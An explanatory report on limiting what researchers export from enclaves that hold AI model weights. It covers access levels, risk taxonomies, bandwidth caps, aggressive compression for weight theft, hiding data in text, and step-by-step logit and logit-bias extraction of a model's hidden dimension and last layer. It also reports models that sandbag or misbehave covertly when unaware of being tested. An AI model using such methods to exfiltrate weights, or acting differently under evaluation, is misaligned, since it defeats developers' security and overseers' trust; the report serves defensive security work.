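# Controlling what researchers can export from an enclave holding model weights

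## What researchers take out of a model enclave, and what it can give away

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually keep them closed. Outsiders can send such a model text and read its replies, but they cannot download it or examine its internal workings. Researchers who need more access, often to check a developer's safety claims, can study the model in an enclave, a secured computing environment that the model does not leave. Their results do have to leave, and those results carry information about the model. Export control here means deciding which results may leave, in what form and in what quantity, and is unrelated to trade law. Engineers call the outgoing data egress.

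A research team might suspect a closed model of sandbagging, which means doing worse on tests of dangerous skills than it could. After working in the enclave for a few weeks, the team might want to take out transcripts of the model's answers, a table of scores, a probe (a small classifier trained to detect signs of deception in the model's internal computations) and a figure showing how well the probe works at each layer of the model.

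In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest on models they had full access to. One group prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second group had to find those sandbaggers. By reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes, the second group classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes caught one sandbagger but also raised false alarms over harmless quirks such as double negatives. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagger to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so the group still classified only two of the five correctly. The rules also required evidence that a referee could follow, with a legibility score of at least 4 out of 7. A team studying a closed model has readers who are harder to convince because they cannot rerun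 anything, so it wants to export the transcripts and the probe along with the verdict.

To see what those exports contain, it helps to follow one query through the model. A language model consists of a very large collection of learned numbers, the weights, and an architecture that fixes how to combine them. Whoever has both can run the model without its developer. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it using its own share of the weights. The numbers in transit are the activations. The length of the list is the hidden dimension, a basic fact about the architecture. At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits *z* into probabilities for the next token:

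*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a coefficient, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A gradient measures how much an output, or the error on a training example, changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Training a model mostly means using gradients to adjust its weights so that the error gets smaller. If the team repeats the training experiment, it may also produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed.

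The enclave can be stricter than this team would like. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety-test prompts, run on a chip that encrypts whatever it holds in memory. The weights and the prompts went in, and the design lets only aggregate metrics out before the operators shut the enclave down. That is about as little as a useful evaluation can export. The encryption stops the machine's owner from looking in, but it doesn't restrict what goes out. Those limits depend on the software running inside, which both parties have to trust.

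### Four different losses

Developers have several things to lose here, and people often talk about them as if they were one.

The most damaging leak would be a copy of the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safety training, and the developer can't take it back. None of the team's four exports is a copy, but someone might be able to combine many exports to reconstruct the weights, or a useful part of them.

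Knowledge of the architecture is a smaller loss. Nobody can run a model from its hidden dimension and number of layers alone, but those figures can spare a competitor some experiments. Developers guard them separately. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, but withheld the model architecture.

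Someone can imitate a model without its weights or architecture by training another model on its outputs until the second model acquires similar capabilities. This is called distillation, and the outputs can be ordinary text like the transcripts.

Researchers can also reveal trade secrets in what they write. A sentence in the team's write-up about how the developer filtered its training data could be worth more to a rival than a gigabyte of transcripts. That information doesn't have to pass through the enclave, because a researcher can remember it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies fear this kind of leak from evaluators who work on their premises. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Yet the information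 a company most wants to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge the model's risks.

The table sorts the usual exports by what they put at risk. How bad each entry gets depends on quantity and numerical precision.

| Export | Copy of the weights | Architecture | Imitation | Trade secrets in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | None | Little | Main risk | Possible, e.g. hidden instructions |
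| Table of scores | None | None | Very little | Known weaknesses |
| Logits or token probabilities | A small part | Hidden dimension | More per answer than text | None |
| Activations and probes | Parts, given enough data | Hidden dimension | Some | None |
| Gradients | Most direct route | Layer sizes | Some | None |
| Adapter | None alone; a full copy if merged into the base | Layer sizes | Little without the base model | Little |
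| Figures and written report | None | Whatever labels and axes reveal | None | Main risk |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites published attacks for several of these entries. It reports that token probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, and that access to activations and gradients may allow someone to recover internal parameters or even weights. The second risk is uncertain because a demonstration on a small model does not establish how hard the same attack would be on a large one.

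Two of the team's exports reveal details of the model's architecture without any attack. A simple probe has one coefficient per activation, so the number of coefficients equals the hidden dimension. A figure with one point per layer shows how many layers the model has. The team can easily fix the figure by drawing a smooth curve against relative depth, from 0 to 1, without losing anything that matters to the finding. The probe is harder to fix because anyone applying it needs all the coefficients.

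### Three levels of access

What a team can export depends first on what it can reach. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **AL1, black-box access.** The evaluator sends queries and reads outputs. This includes versions of the model without safety training, and the raw chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- **AL2, grey-box access.** The evaluator also gets the log-probabilities of output tokens, control over how the model picks its next token, and the ability to fine-tune the model on custom data.
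- **AL3, white-box access.** The evaluator gets full access to activations, gradients and logits, and can train the model towards an objective of the evaluator's own choosing.

Each level also sets which documents researchers receive and how long they have access. AL1 gives them basic facts about training topics and safeguards and at least 20 business days. AL3 gives them full internal evaluation reports and a longer period. In practice, access has fallen short of even AL1. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though this is their own interpretation. The Code asks for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

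The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has since set up a taskforce on outside access to closed models. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts levels AL1 to AL3 of the scale with changes. It moves raw chain of thought up from AL1 to AL2. It is also unclear whether AL2 includes activations. Charnock and colleagues class some access to activations as grey-box but leave them off their AL2 list, while the taskforce allows selected activations at that level. A contract that promised only "AL2 access" would therefore leave the sandbagging team unsure whether it could train a probe, let alone export one.

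### Why evaluators want to look inside

Black-box access is still the norm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Some evaluators get somewhat more access. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote interface, with access to the final model, a version with fewer restrictions and the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post.

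The argument for deeper access rests largely on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites two main pieces of evidence. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which it speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%; in another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, which makes tests a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use. The second piece of evidence is Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The written reasoning showed evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while methods that read the activations found unspoken awareness at 6.5%,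 so an evaluator with only transcripts would have missed most of it.

This is a good argument for letting evaluators see activations, with two reservations. Apollo Research is in the business of evaluating models, so it is arguing for its own access. Its claim that training suppresses signals in the activations less easily than signals in the text may well be right, but the false alarms in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues show that training can make a probe less reliable too. If anything, this strengthens the case for export, because a reported figure of 6.5% is only as reliable as the probe that produced it, and outsiders can't judge that probe without seeing it.

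In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, and that researchers from one of them, Goodfire, are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. He adds that this looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own staff. But Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, so the question of what may leave arises there too.

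### How RUSI sorts the risks

The RUSI report is the most systematic attempt so far to set types of access against types of harm. Hurel and colleagues drew on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all, including staff of AI companies. Google supported the project. The result is a list of seven risk categories:

- **Model theft:** someone acquires a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
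- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about training methods and data to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through human or technical error.
- **Credential compromise:** an intruder uses an evaluator's stolen login.
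- **Access persistence:** access outlives the period that the developer authorised.

Weaponisation, the use of the model's capabilities to do real harm, is a separate possible outcome. The categories do not match the four losses above. Model theft covers both a copy of the weights and a distilled imitation, although the two need different defences. Keeping the weights locked up does not stop somebody from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation.

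The report's Access–Risk Matrix then rates each of these categories for each type of access. The matrix lists eight types of access, though the text gives the number as six in one place and seven in another. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and for accidental exposure. Plain querying rates medium for theft and high for jailbreaks. Evaluation data and results, which would include the team's small table of scores, rate high for accidental exposure because they can show where a model's defences are weak. By these ratings, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall.

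These ratings are expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. The ratings don't estimate how often such attacks happen or what they cost, and public data on incidents is too thin to support such estimates. The matrix is also weak as a guide to export decisions because it puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That distinction is central in an enclave, where a team may compute with every weight in the model but leave with only a single probe. The matrix rates the access used for the computation rather than the probe that leaves the enclave.

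### The careless, the malicious and the impersonated

The same export can be an accident, a theft or a break-in, depending on who sends it. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise, and treat stolen credentials as a danger for every type of access.

A careless researcher exports too much without meaning harm, such as a debugging log that contains raw activations or a results folder that ends up in open cloud storage. The report's example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and all of it, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. "Accidental" doesn't quite fit this case, because whoever posted the files presumably meant to, even though Meta did not intend it. Those researchers had also received the weights themselves, whereas an enclave would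 let them study the model without receiving the weights.

A malicious researcher has the same permissions as a careless one, and can plan exports that each look like normal work but together let them reconstruct something the enclave is meant to protect. Training and clear rules help with carelessness but do little against this. Contracts and vetting may deter a researcher with a career to lose, but are less likely to deter one who works for a foreign intelligence service.

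If an intruder steals a researcher's account, the contract is worthless even if the researcher is honest, because the intruder never signed it. In August 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to a chatbot called Drift and used them to extract large volumes of customer data from companies that had connected it to their Salesforce systems. The requests appeared to come from a trusted partner. Stronger logins and automatic expiry, both of which RUSI recommends, make this harder. But a developer cannot count on knowing which of the three people is at the keyboard, and a cap on how much data can leave applies to all of them.

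## Limits on how much data may leave

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A thief can copy private emails or a company's source code in moments, but a leading model takes up a terabyte (a million megabytes) or more. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed using this size as a defence by restricting the total amount of data that can leave a developer's servers. Even someone who had taken over every machine inside would still have to get the weights out within that limit. He estimated about a 25% chance that this could cheaply stop all theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

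### Why the method of theft doesn't matter

A message of *N* bits can take 2ᴺ different forms, so its receiver can tell apart at most that many possibilities. If the weights hold *M* bits that the receiver cannot predict, there are 2ᴹ equally likely versions of them. The receiver's chance of naming the right one is therefore at most

2ᴺ / 2ᴹ = 2ᴺ⁻ᴹ

When the message is 100 bits too short, that chance is already below one in 10³⁰. Encryption, clever queries and data hidden in ordinary prose make no difference, because each still produces a string of *N* bits.

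The bound holds only if the cap counts everything that crosses the boundary, including file names and error messages, and if data can't leave another way, such as on a drive in someone's pocket. Greenblatt still thought that forcing thieves to attempt physical theft would be a big win.

A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. If the enclave lets out 100 MB a day, a complete copy takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the model will be obsolete by then. But a thief may settle for a less precise copy. At 1 bit per weight, the file shrinks to 125 GB and the theft takes 1,250 days, or about 3.4 years. How well a cap protects the weights therefore depends on how small a useful copy can be.

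### How small a stolen copy can get

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model still has to answer quickly, which limits how far they can compress it. A thief can go further, because the weights need to be unpacked only once and more training can then repair the damage. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much more compression this allows.

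Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and clusters similar groups. It replaces each group with a short code that points to the average of its cluster, then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, in up to four rounds. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further on ordinary text to repair it. For Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, this used a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training.

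The table applies their compression levels to the trillion-weight model. The scores are from Qwen2-1.5B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing earns about 25%. Before compression, Qwen2-1.5B scored 56.5%.

| Bits per weight | Size at a trillion weights | Days at 100 MB a day | MMLU score of Qwen2-1.5B after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 10,000 | Not tested |
| 2.03 | 254 GB | 2,540 | 55.5% |
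| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1,440 | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 725 | 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 125 | Not tested |

Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the ability came from the compressed copy. Brown and colleagues claim 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but their quality tests support roughly the low end of that range. Compressing the model 14-fold, from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, lowered its score by 1.6 points. At 0.58 bits, the model lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it got only a twentieth of the repair training.

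The 0.1-bit figure comes from Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals but did not run full evaluations, so nobody knows how well such a copy would work. By the same measure, larger models were easier to compress. This is a concern because a model worth putting in an enclave is probably larger than any of the models tested.

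If thieves can compress the weights, a developer that wants theft to take 10,000 days has to lower the cap in proportion. A cap of 100 MB a day becomes about 14 MB if 1.15 bits per weight are enough for a useful copy, and 1.25 MB if 0.1 bits are enough. The lower cap seems prudent, since it has to hold for years and compression methods will probably improve.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress and gained 3% to 10%. They also embedded a watermark that records where and when a copy originated. It survived further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts at removal. The watermark can help trace a theft, but it doesn't let the developer raise the cap.

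### Caps in a draft standard and at Anthropic

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves the "Weight Enclaves" that hold model weights. The limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed in 2024. It means protection that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers.

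The developer has to set the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take them unacceptably long. The draft leaves the specific thresholds as open questions. Its stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where that's false, the developer needs other controls. Transfers above the limit have to go on encrypted physical media.

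Thiergart and colleagues recommend staying under the limit by processing outputs inside the enclave before export. Developers can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, combine results into aggregates, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Aggregation would suit the sandbagging team's table of scores, but the team could not remove the reasoning without losing any written signs of evaluation awareness from its transcripts. In the draft, data that leaves a Weight Enclave enters a larger secure network with no outside connection, so an outside researcher's results would still need another way out.

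Anthropic already uses a cap of this kind. In a May 2025 report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, which suggests that they weren't that low yet. The report includes no figures. Anthropic also reported that imposing the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. The ASL-3 safeguards were not designed to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so even a well-set limit at this level would not be enough against the threats that the SL5 draft addresses.

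### Making room by compressing honest exports

A cap on exports must be high enough to meet honest users' needs, which makes it almost useless for a public service. The blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a rough guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. A cap that allowed all of this text through would delay a thief by only about a day.

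Export limits can protect weights much better in an enclave for researchers. The same post roughly estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers and their coding agents generate 5 GB of outgoing data a week. At that rate, 1 TB of weights would take 1,400 days to leave, but only 175 days if compressed to 125 GB. Most of that traffic is everyday work that could stay inside an enclave.

Compressing the honest text allows a tighter cap in either setting. The sender and the receiver keep copies of the same small language model, which predicts each next token. Sending a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with an even chance takes 1 bit and a token with one chance in a thousand takes about 10. Most words in an ordinary answer are fairly predictable, so the total is small, and the receiver recovers the text exactly.

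*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested compression on real chatbot conversations. By the paper's measure, the standard compression program gzip reduced the text to 77% of its original size. A small open model, Mistral-7B, reduced it to 18%, and adding adapters trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when software picked the adapter from the user's prompt alone. For the public service in the example, that stretches one day to about ten.

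Asking the model to rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as tersely as possible before compression reduced them to less than 4% of their original size. This might be fine for a customer who only wants the solution, but it is useless for a transcript offered as evidence, because readers need to see what the model actually wrote. Research exports can therefore use only compression methods that preserve the exact text.

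The "10 bits" in the title refer to a more extreme design. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its attempt. The larger Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Because Opus can reconstruct Haiku's questions, only the ten answers have to leave the secure side. Opus's full answer to a competition maths problem would take about 18,000 bits.

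With these ten bits, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not. These figures overstate how much Opus's answers helped. The 72% comes from just 12 number-theory problems, and Haiku solved 67% of those by answering its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Haiku recovered 7.9% with Opus's answers and 6.5% with its own. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied. According to the blog post, the scheme isn't ready for use.

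The exact compression is the useful part for an enclave, but Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker can use the same techniques to pack more proprietary information into each bit. The developer is certain to benefit only if it lowers the cap by the amount that compression saves. If it leaves the cap unchanged, everyone can export more information.

### Looking for weights hidden in ordinary text

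The basic calculation assumes that every outgoing bit carries stolen weights. If a developer could rule out stolen weights in most of the traffic, the same cap would give more protection.

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested flagging text to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. The filter could be useful despite many false alarms, because even if 100 MB of flagged text left each day, exporting GPT-4's weights, which he took to be 2 TB, would take 20,000 days. However, a capable attacker can evade the filter by hiding data in text that reads normally.

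A stricter check repeats the computation. When a language model picks its next token at random, it uses a generator that starts from a known number, the seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same text, but tiny rounding differences between runs leave some choices open. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that about 2% of tokens were undetermined in this way.

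In one proposal, a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of requests and flags any token that the honest model would have been very unlikely to produce. An attacker who controls the original server can then hide data only in choices that the check would accept. If it would accept *k* different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* hidden bits. Adding up all positions gives an upper limit for the whole text, whatever method the attacker uses to hide data.

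The tests used four open models and 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stolen data could make up less than 0.5% of the information that the text might otherwise carry. That slows a thief more than 200-fold. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as 10⁻² and the introduction as 10⁻² percent, a hundredfold difference that matters to a security team that has to investigate the alarms.

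The bound also depends on a trustworthy checking server, logs that nobody can alter and a secret choice of which outputs to check. Even with all three, the check shows only that an output came from the intended computation. That is enough for the sandbagging team's transcripts. But if a researcher's own program copies weights into a results file, rerunning the program produces the same file and the check passes, so someone has to judge the program itself.

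### From a daily cap to a budget for each project

A daily limit suits a service that runs indefinitely, but a research project ends, so it can have an information budget instead, which is a fixed total number of bits it may export. This removes the temptation to extend a project just to export more, and lets a team export most of its results in the final week. Some rate limit is still useful, because it gives the developer time to react if an intruder tries to use the whole budget in an afternoon.

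The teams' export budgets have to be set together. If 50 teams work with the same trillion-weight model and each may export 100 MB a day, together they can export 5 GB a day, enough for the 125 GB copy in 25 days. Even if every team were honest, one intruder with enough stolen logins could export the copy by taking a different part of the weights through each account.

Brown and colleagues model this kind of theft for a public service. The number of days it takes is

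*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *U* × *s*)

Stealing the weights takes *cM*/(*EUs*) days, where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *U* the number of accounts and *s* the share of the received bits that can carry hidden data. If the model has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, and 200,000 accounts each receive ten pages of text per day with a hidden share of one tenth, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, this compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

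The detection rate is an assumption, and so is its independence from how greedy the thief is. Still, the calculation shows why a long delay is valuable mainly to a developer that is actively looking for theft. In an enclave the numbers differ in both directions. There are far fewer accounts, but a file of numbers can carry far more hidden data than a page of prose. A malicious team that stays within its budget also creates no unusual traffic to notice. It is therefore safer to cap the total across all projects first and divide it afterwards:

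budget per project = (acceptable fraction × smallest useful copy) / number of projects over the model's life

If the developer lets at most a tenth of the 12.5 GB copy ever leave, 50 projects get 25 MB each. If it is confident that no copy below 1 bit per weight would be useful, the same fraction gives each project 250 MB. The tenfold difference comes entirely from uncertainty about how well extreme compression works. The choice of a tenth is also a judgement. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That seems right for someone who wants to run the model, but less so for someone who wants to study how it was built.

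The table compares some common exports with the stricter budget of 25 MB. The assumed hidden dimension is 8,192, with 16 bits per activation or probe coefficient, and the assumed answer length is Opus's average on competition maths.

| Export | Approximate size | Fits in 25 MB? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on 10,000 questions | 1.25 kB | Easily |
| One simple probe | 16 kB | Easily |
| Transcripts of 10,000 answers | 22 MB, or about 2 MB compressed | Yes |
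| One adapter | 10 to 200 MB | Only the smallest |
| Activations at one layer for the same 10,000 answers | 177 GB | No |

The export budget hardly restricts a team that studies the model's behaviour, but it rules out exporting large activation datasets. Activations from one layer, recorded over a modest set of answers, can take up more space than a compressed copy of the whole model. A team that needs such datasets has to analyse them inside the enclave.

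### What a small export can still reveal

Limits on outgoing data protect small secrets less well than large ones. The blog post on text compression gives the example of an organisation that runs a public model with a private 100 MB adapter. At 1 GB of outgoing data a day, the adapter could leave in 2.4 hours. A lightly modified public model presents a similar problem, because a thief who already has the public weights needs only the difference. In the formula 2ᴺ⁻ᴹ, *M* counts only what the receiver can't already predict, which can be much less than the file size.

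Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic about upload limits because developers, OpenAI in particular, had begun to favour smaller models. He also pointed out that an attacker inside the data centre could train a small imitation of the model and export that instead, though this would occupy many chips for a long time and be hard to hide. A cap doesn't rule out distillation from exported answers, so developers also use query budgets.

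A cap also applies to all data equally, so a sentence that reveals a trade secret passes as easily as any other unless a reviewer catches it. Some technical facts take even less space than a sentence. The hidden dimension of 8,192 fits in 14 bits, less than two letters of plain text, and no enclave can set its cap that low and still let researchers export anything useful.

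## Model structure recovered from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can reveal its hidden dimension, even if the developer keeps that number out of every document. The last layer produces a regular pattern in the probabilities, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out the hidden dimension from that pattern. With more data, they can reconstruct most of the last layer.

### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

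At its last step, the model multiplies its final activations, a vector *g* of length *h*, by a matrix *W*:

*z* = *Wg*

*W* has *h* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is one logit per token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. LLaMA-65B, for example, calculates 32,000 logits from a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

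A toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows the effect. The table gives its logits after three prompts.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *g* = (5, 0) | Prompt 2, *g* = (0, 5) | Prompt 3, *g* = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | (1, −1) | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| E | (2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The logits for prompt 3 are 0.6 times those for prompt 1 plus 0.8 times those for prompt 2. The logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for the first two, because two numbers determine all five logits. Someone who saw only the logits could conclude that the hidden dimension is 2. For a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192, the first 8,192 prompts can each give logits that are not a weighted sum of earlier ones, but the logits for every later prompt are.

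Real logits never fit such a mixture exactly because of rounding errors, so attackers use a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition. It finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along it. The hidden dimension is the number of singular values above zero. The toy table's values are 19.2, 9.0 and 0, so its hidden dimension is 2. In a real model the zeros come out as very small numbers, so the attacker looks for where the values suddenly drop.

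Model interfaces usually return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) instead of logits, but this does little to hide the model's structure. For any one prompt, each token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. An attacker can cancel that number by subtracting the prompt's average log-probability from each value, and the pattern in the logits remains.

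### Extracting the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this argument into an attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They first tested it on six open models, whose hidden dimensions were known, and got within 1 of the true value for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because some of the model's dimensions contribute so little that they disappear at ordinary numerical precision.

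The same decomposition also gives the attacker *WG*, the last layer *W* multiplied by an *h* × *h* matrix *G* that the outputs don't determine. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of *W* and the two entries of every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so an attacker couldn't tell from the logits which version was real. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can fully resolve this kind of ambiguity from outputs alone.

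With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The paper's text claims that extracting the whole layer also worked on all five models, but the results table marks this step as not carried out for the last three. Firm evidence of stolen weights therefore covers only ada and babbage, both small, old models. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, after the researchers used the real weights to work out *G*. For comparison, random weights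 differed from the real ones by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA-65B, it has 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer's weights, but considered the attack important because nobody had extracted precise information of this kind from a deployed language model before.

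### Rebuilding logits that the interface hides

OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this setting to encourage or block particular words. Carlini and colleagues used it to push other tokens into the top five, so that the interface would show their log-probabilities too.

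Suppose an interface to the toy model shows only the top two tokens. After prompt 3, the most likely token is E, with a logit of 10, and the attacker wants to know the logit of D. Adding a bias of 12 to D raises it from −1 to 11, and the interface now returns log-probabilities of −0.33 for D and −1.33 for E. D is ahead by 1. Without the bias it would be behind by 11, which is the true difference between the two logits. In general, for a token *i*, a reference token *R* and a bias *B*,

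*zᵢ* − *z*_R = (log *pᵢ* − *B*) − log *p*_R

With five visible tokens, one serves as the reference, so each query reveals four logits. To find the hidden dimension, the attacker needs slightly more than *h* logits for each of slightly more than *h* prompts. Extracting *W* requires logits for the whole vocabulary, which explains the higher prices in the table.

Hiding the log-probabilities makes recovering model structure slower but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the logit of the model's original choice. By adjusting many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit. With log-probabilities, they got 23 bits with a quarter of a query per logit.

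Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak and added a shortcut. Once an attacker has *h* complete sets of logits, each further set takes only *h* values. In the toy table, someone who knows the columns for prompts 1 and 2 needs only the logits of A and B for prompt 3. Those values, 3 and 4, fix the mixture at 0.6 and 0.8, which determines the other three logits. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the shortcut cuts the number of queries per set from 25,000 to 800 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. One person can collect the first *h* sets and publish them for everyone else to use.

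In one study, researchers collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the real dimension was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted answers would inflate the count. They then inferred that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time, like other models of that width. Both inferences are plausible, but the researchers measured only the upper limit of about 4,650.

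### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a user's prompt in 2023, which closed one route of attack. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI also stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google changed its interface too. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was relying on the cost of the slower method to protect its models.

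The slower method still worked more than a year later. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's interface then offered a logit bias, a setting that always picks the most likely token, and that token's log-probability. A user could calculate any other token's log-probability by finding the bias at which it took over and subtracting that bias from the log-probability of the original top token. The researchers wanted to recover hidden prompts, since log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the preceding text. A file of exported log-probabilities can therefore disclose a developer's confidential instructions even though it contains no words.

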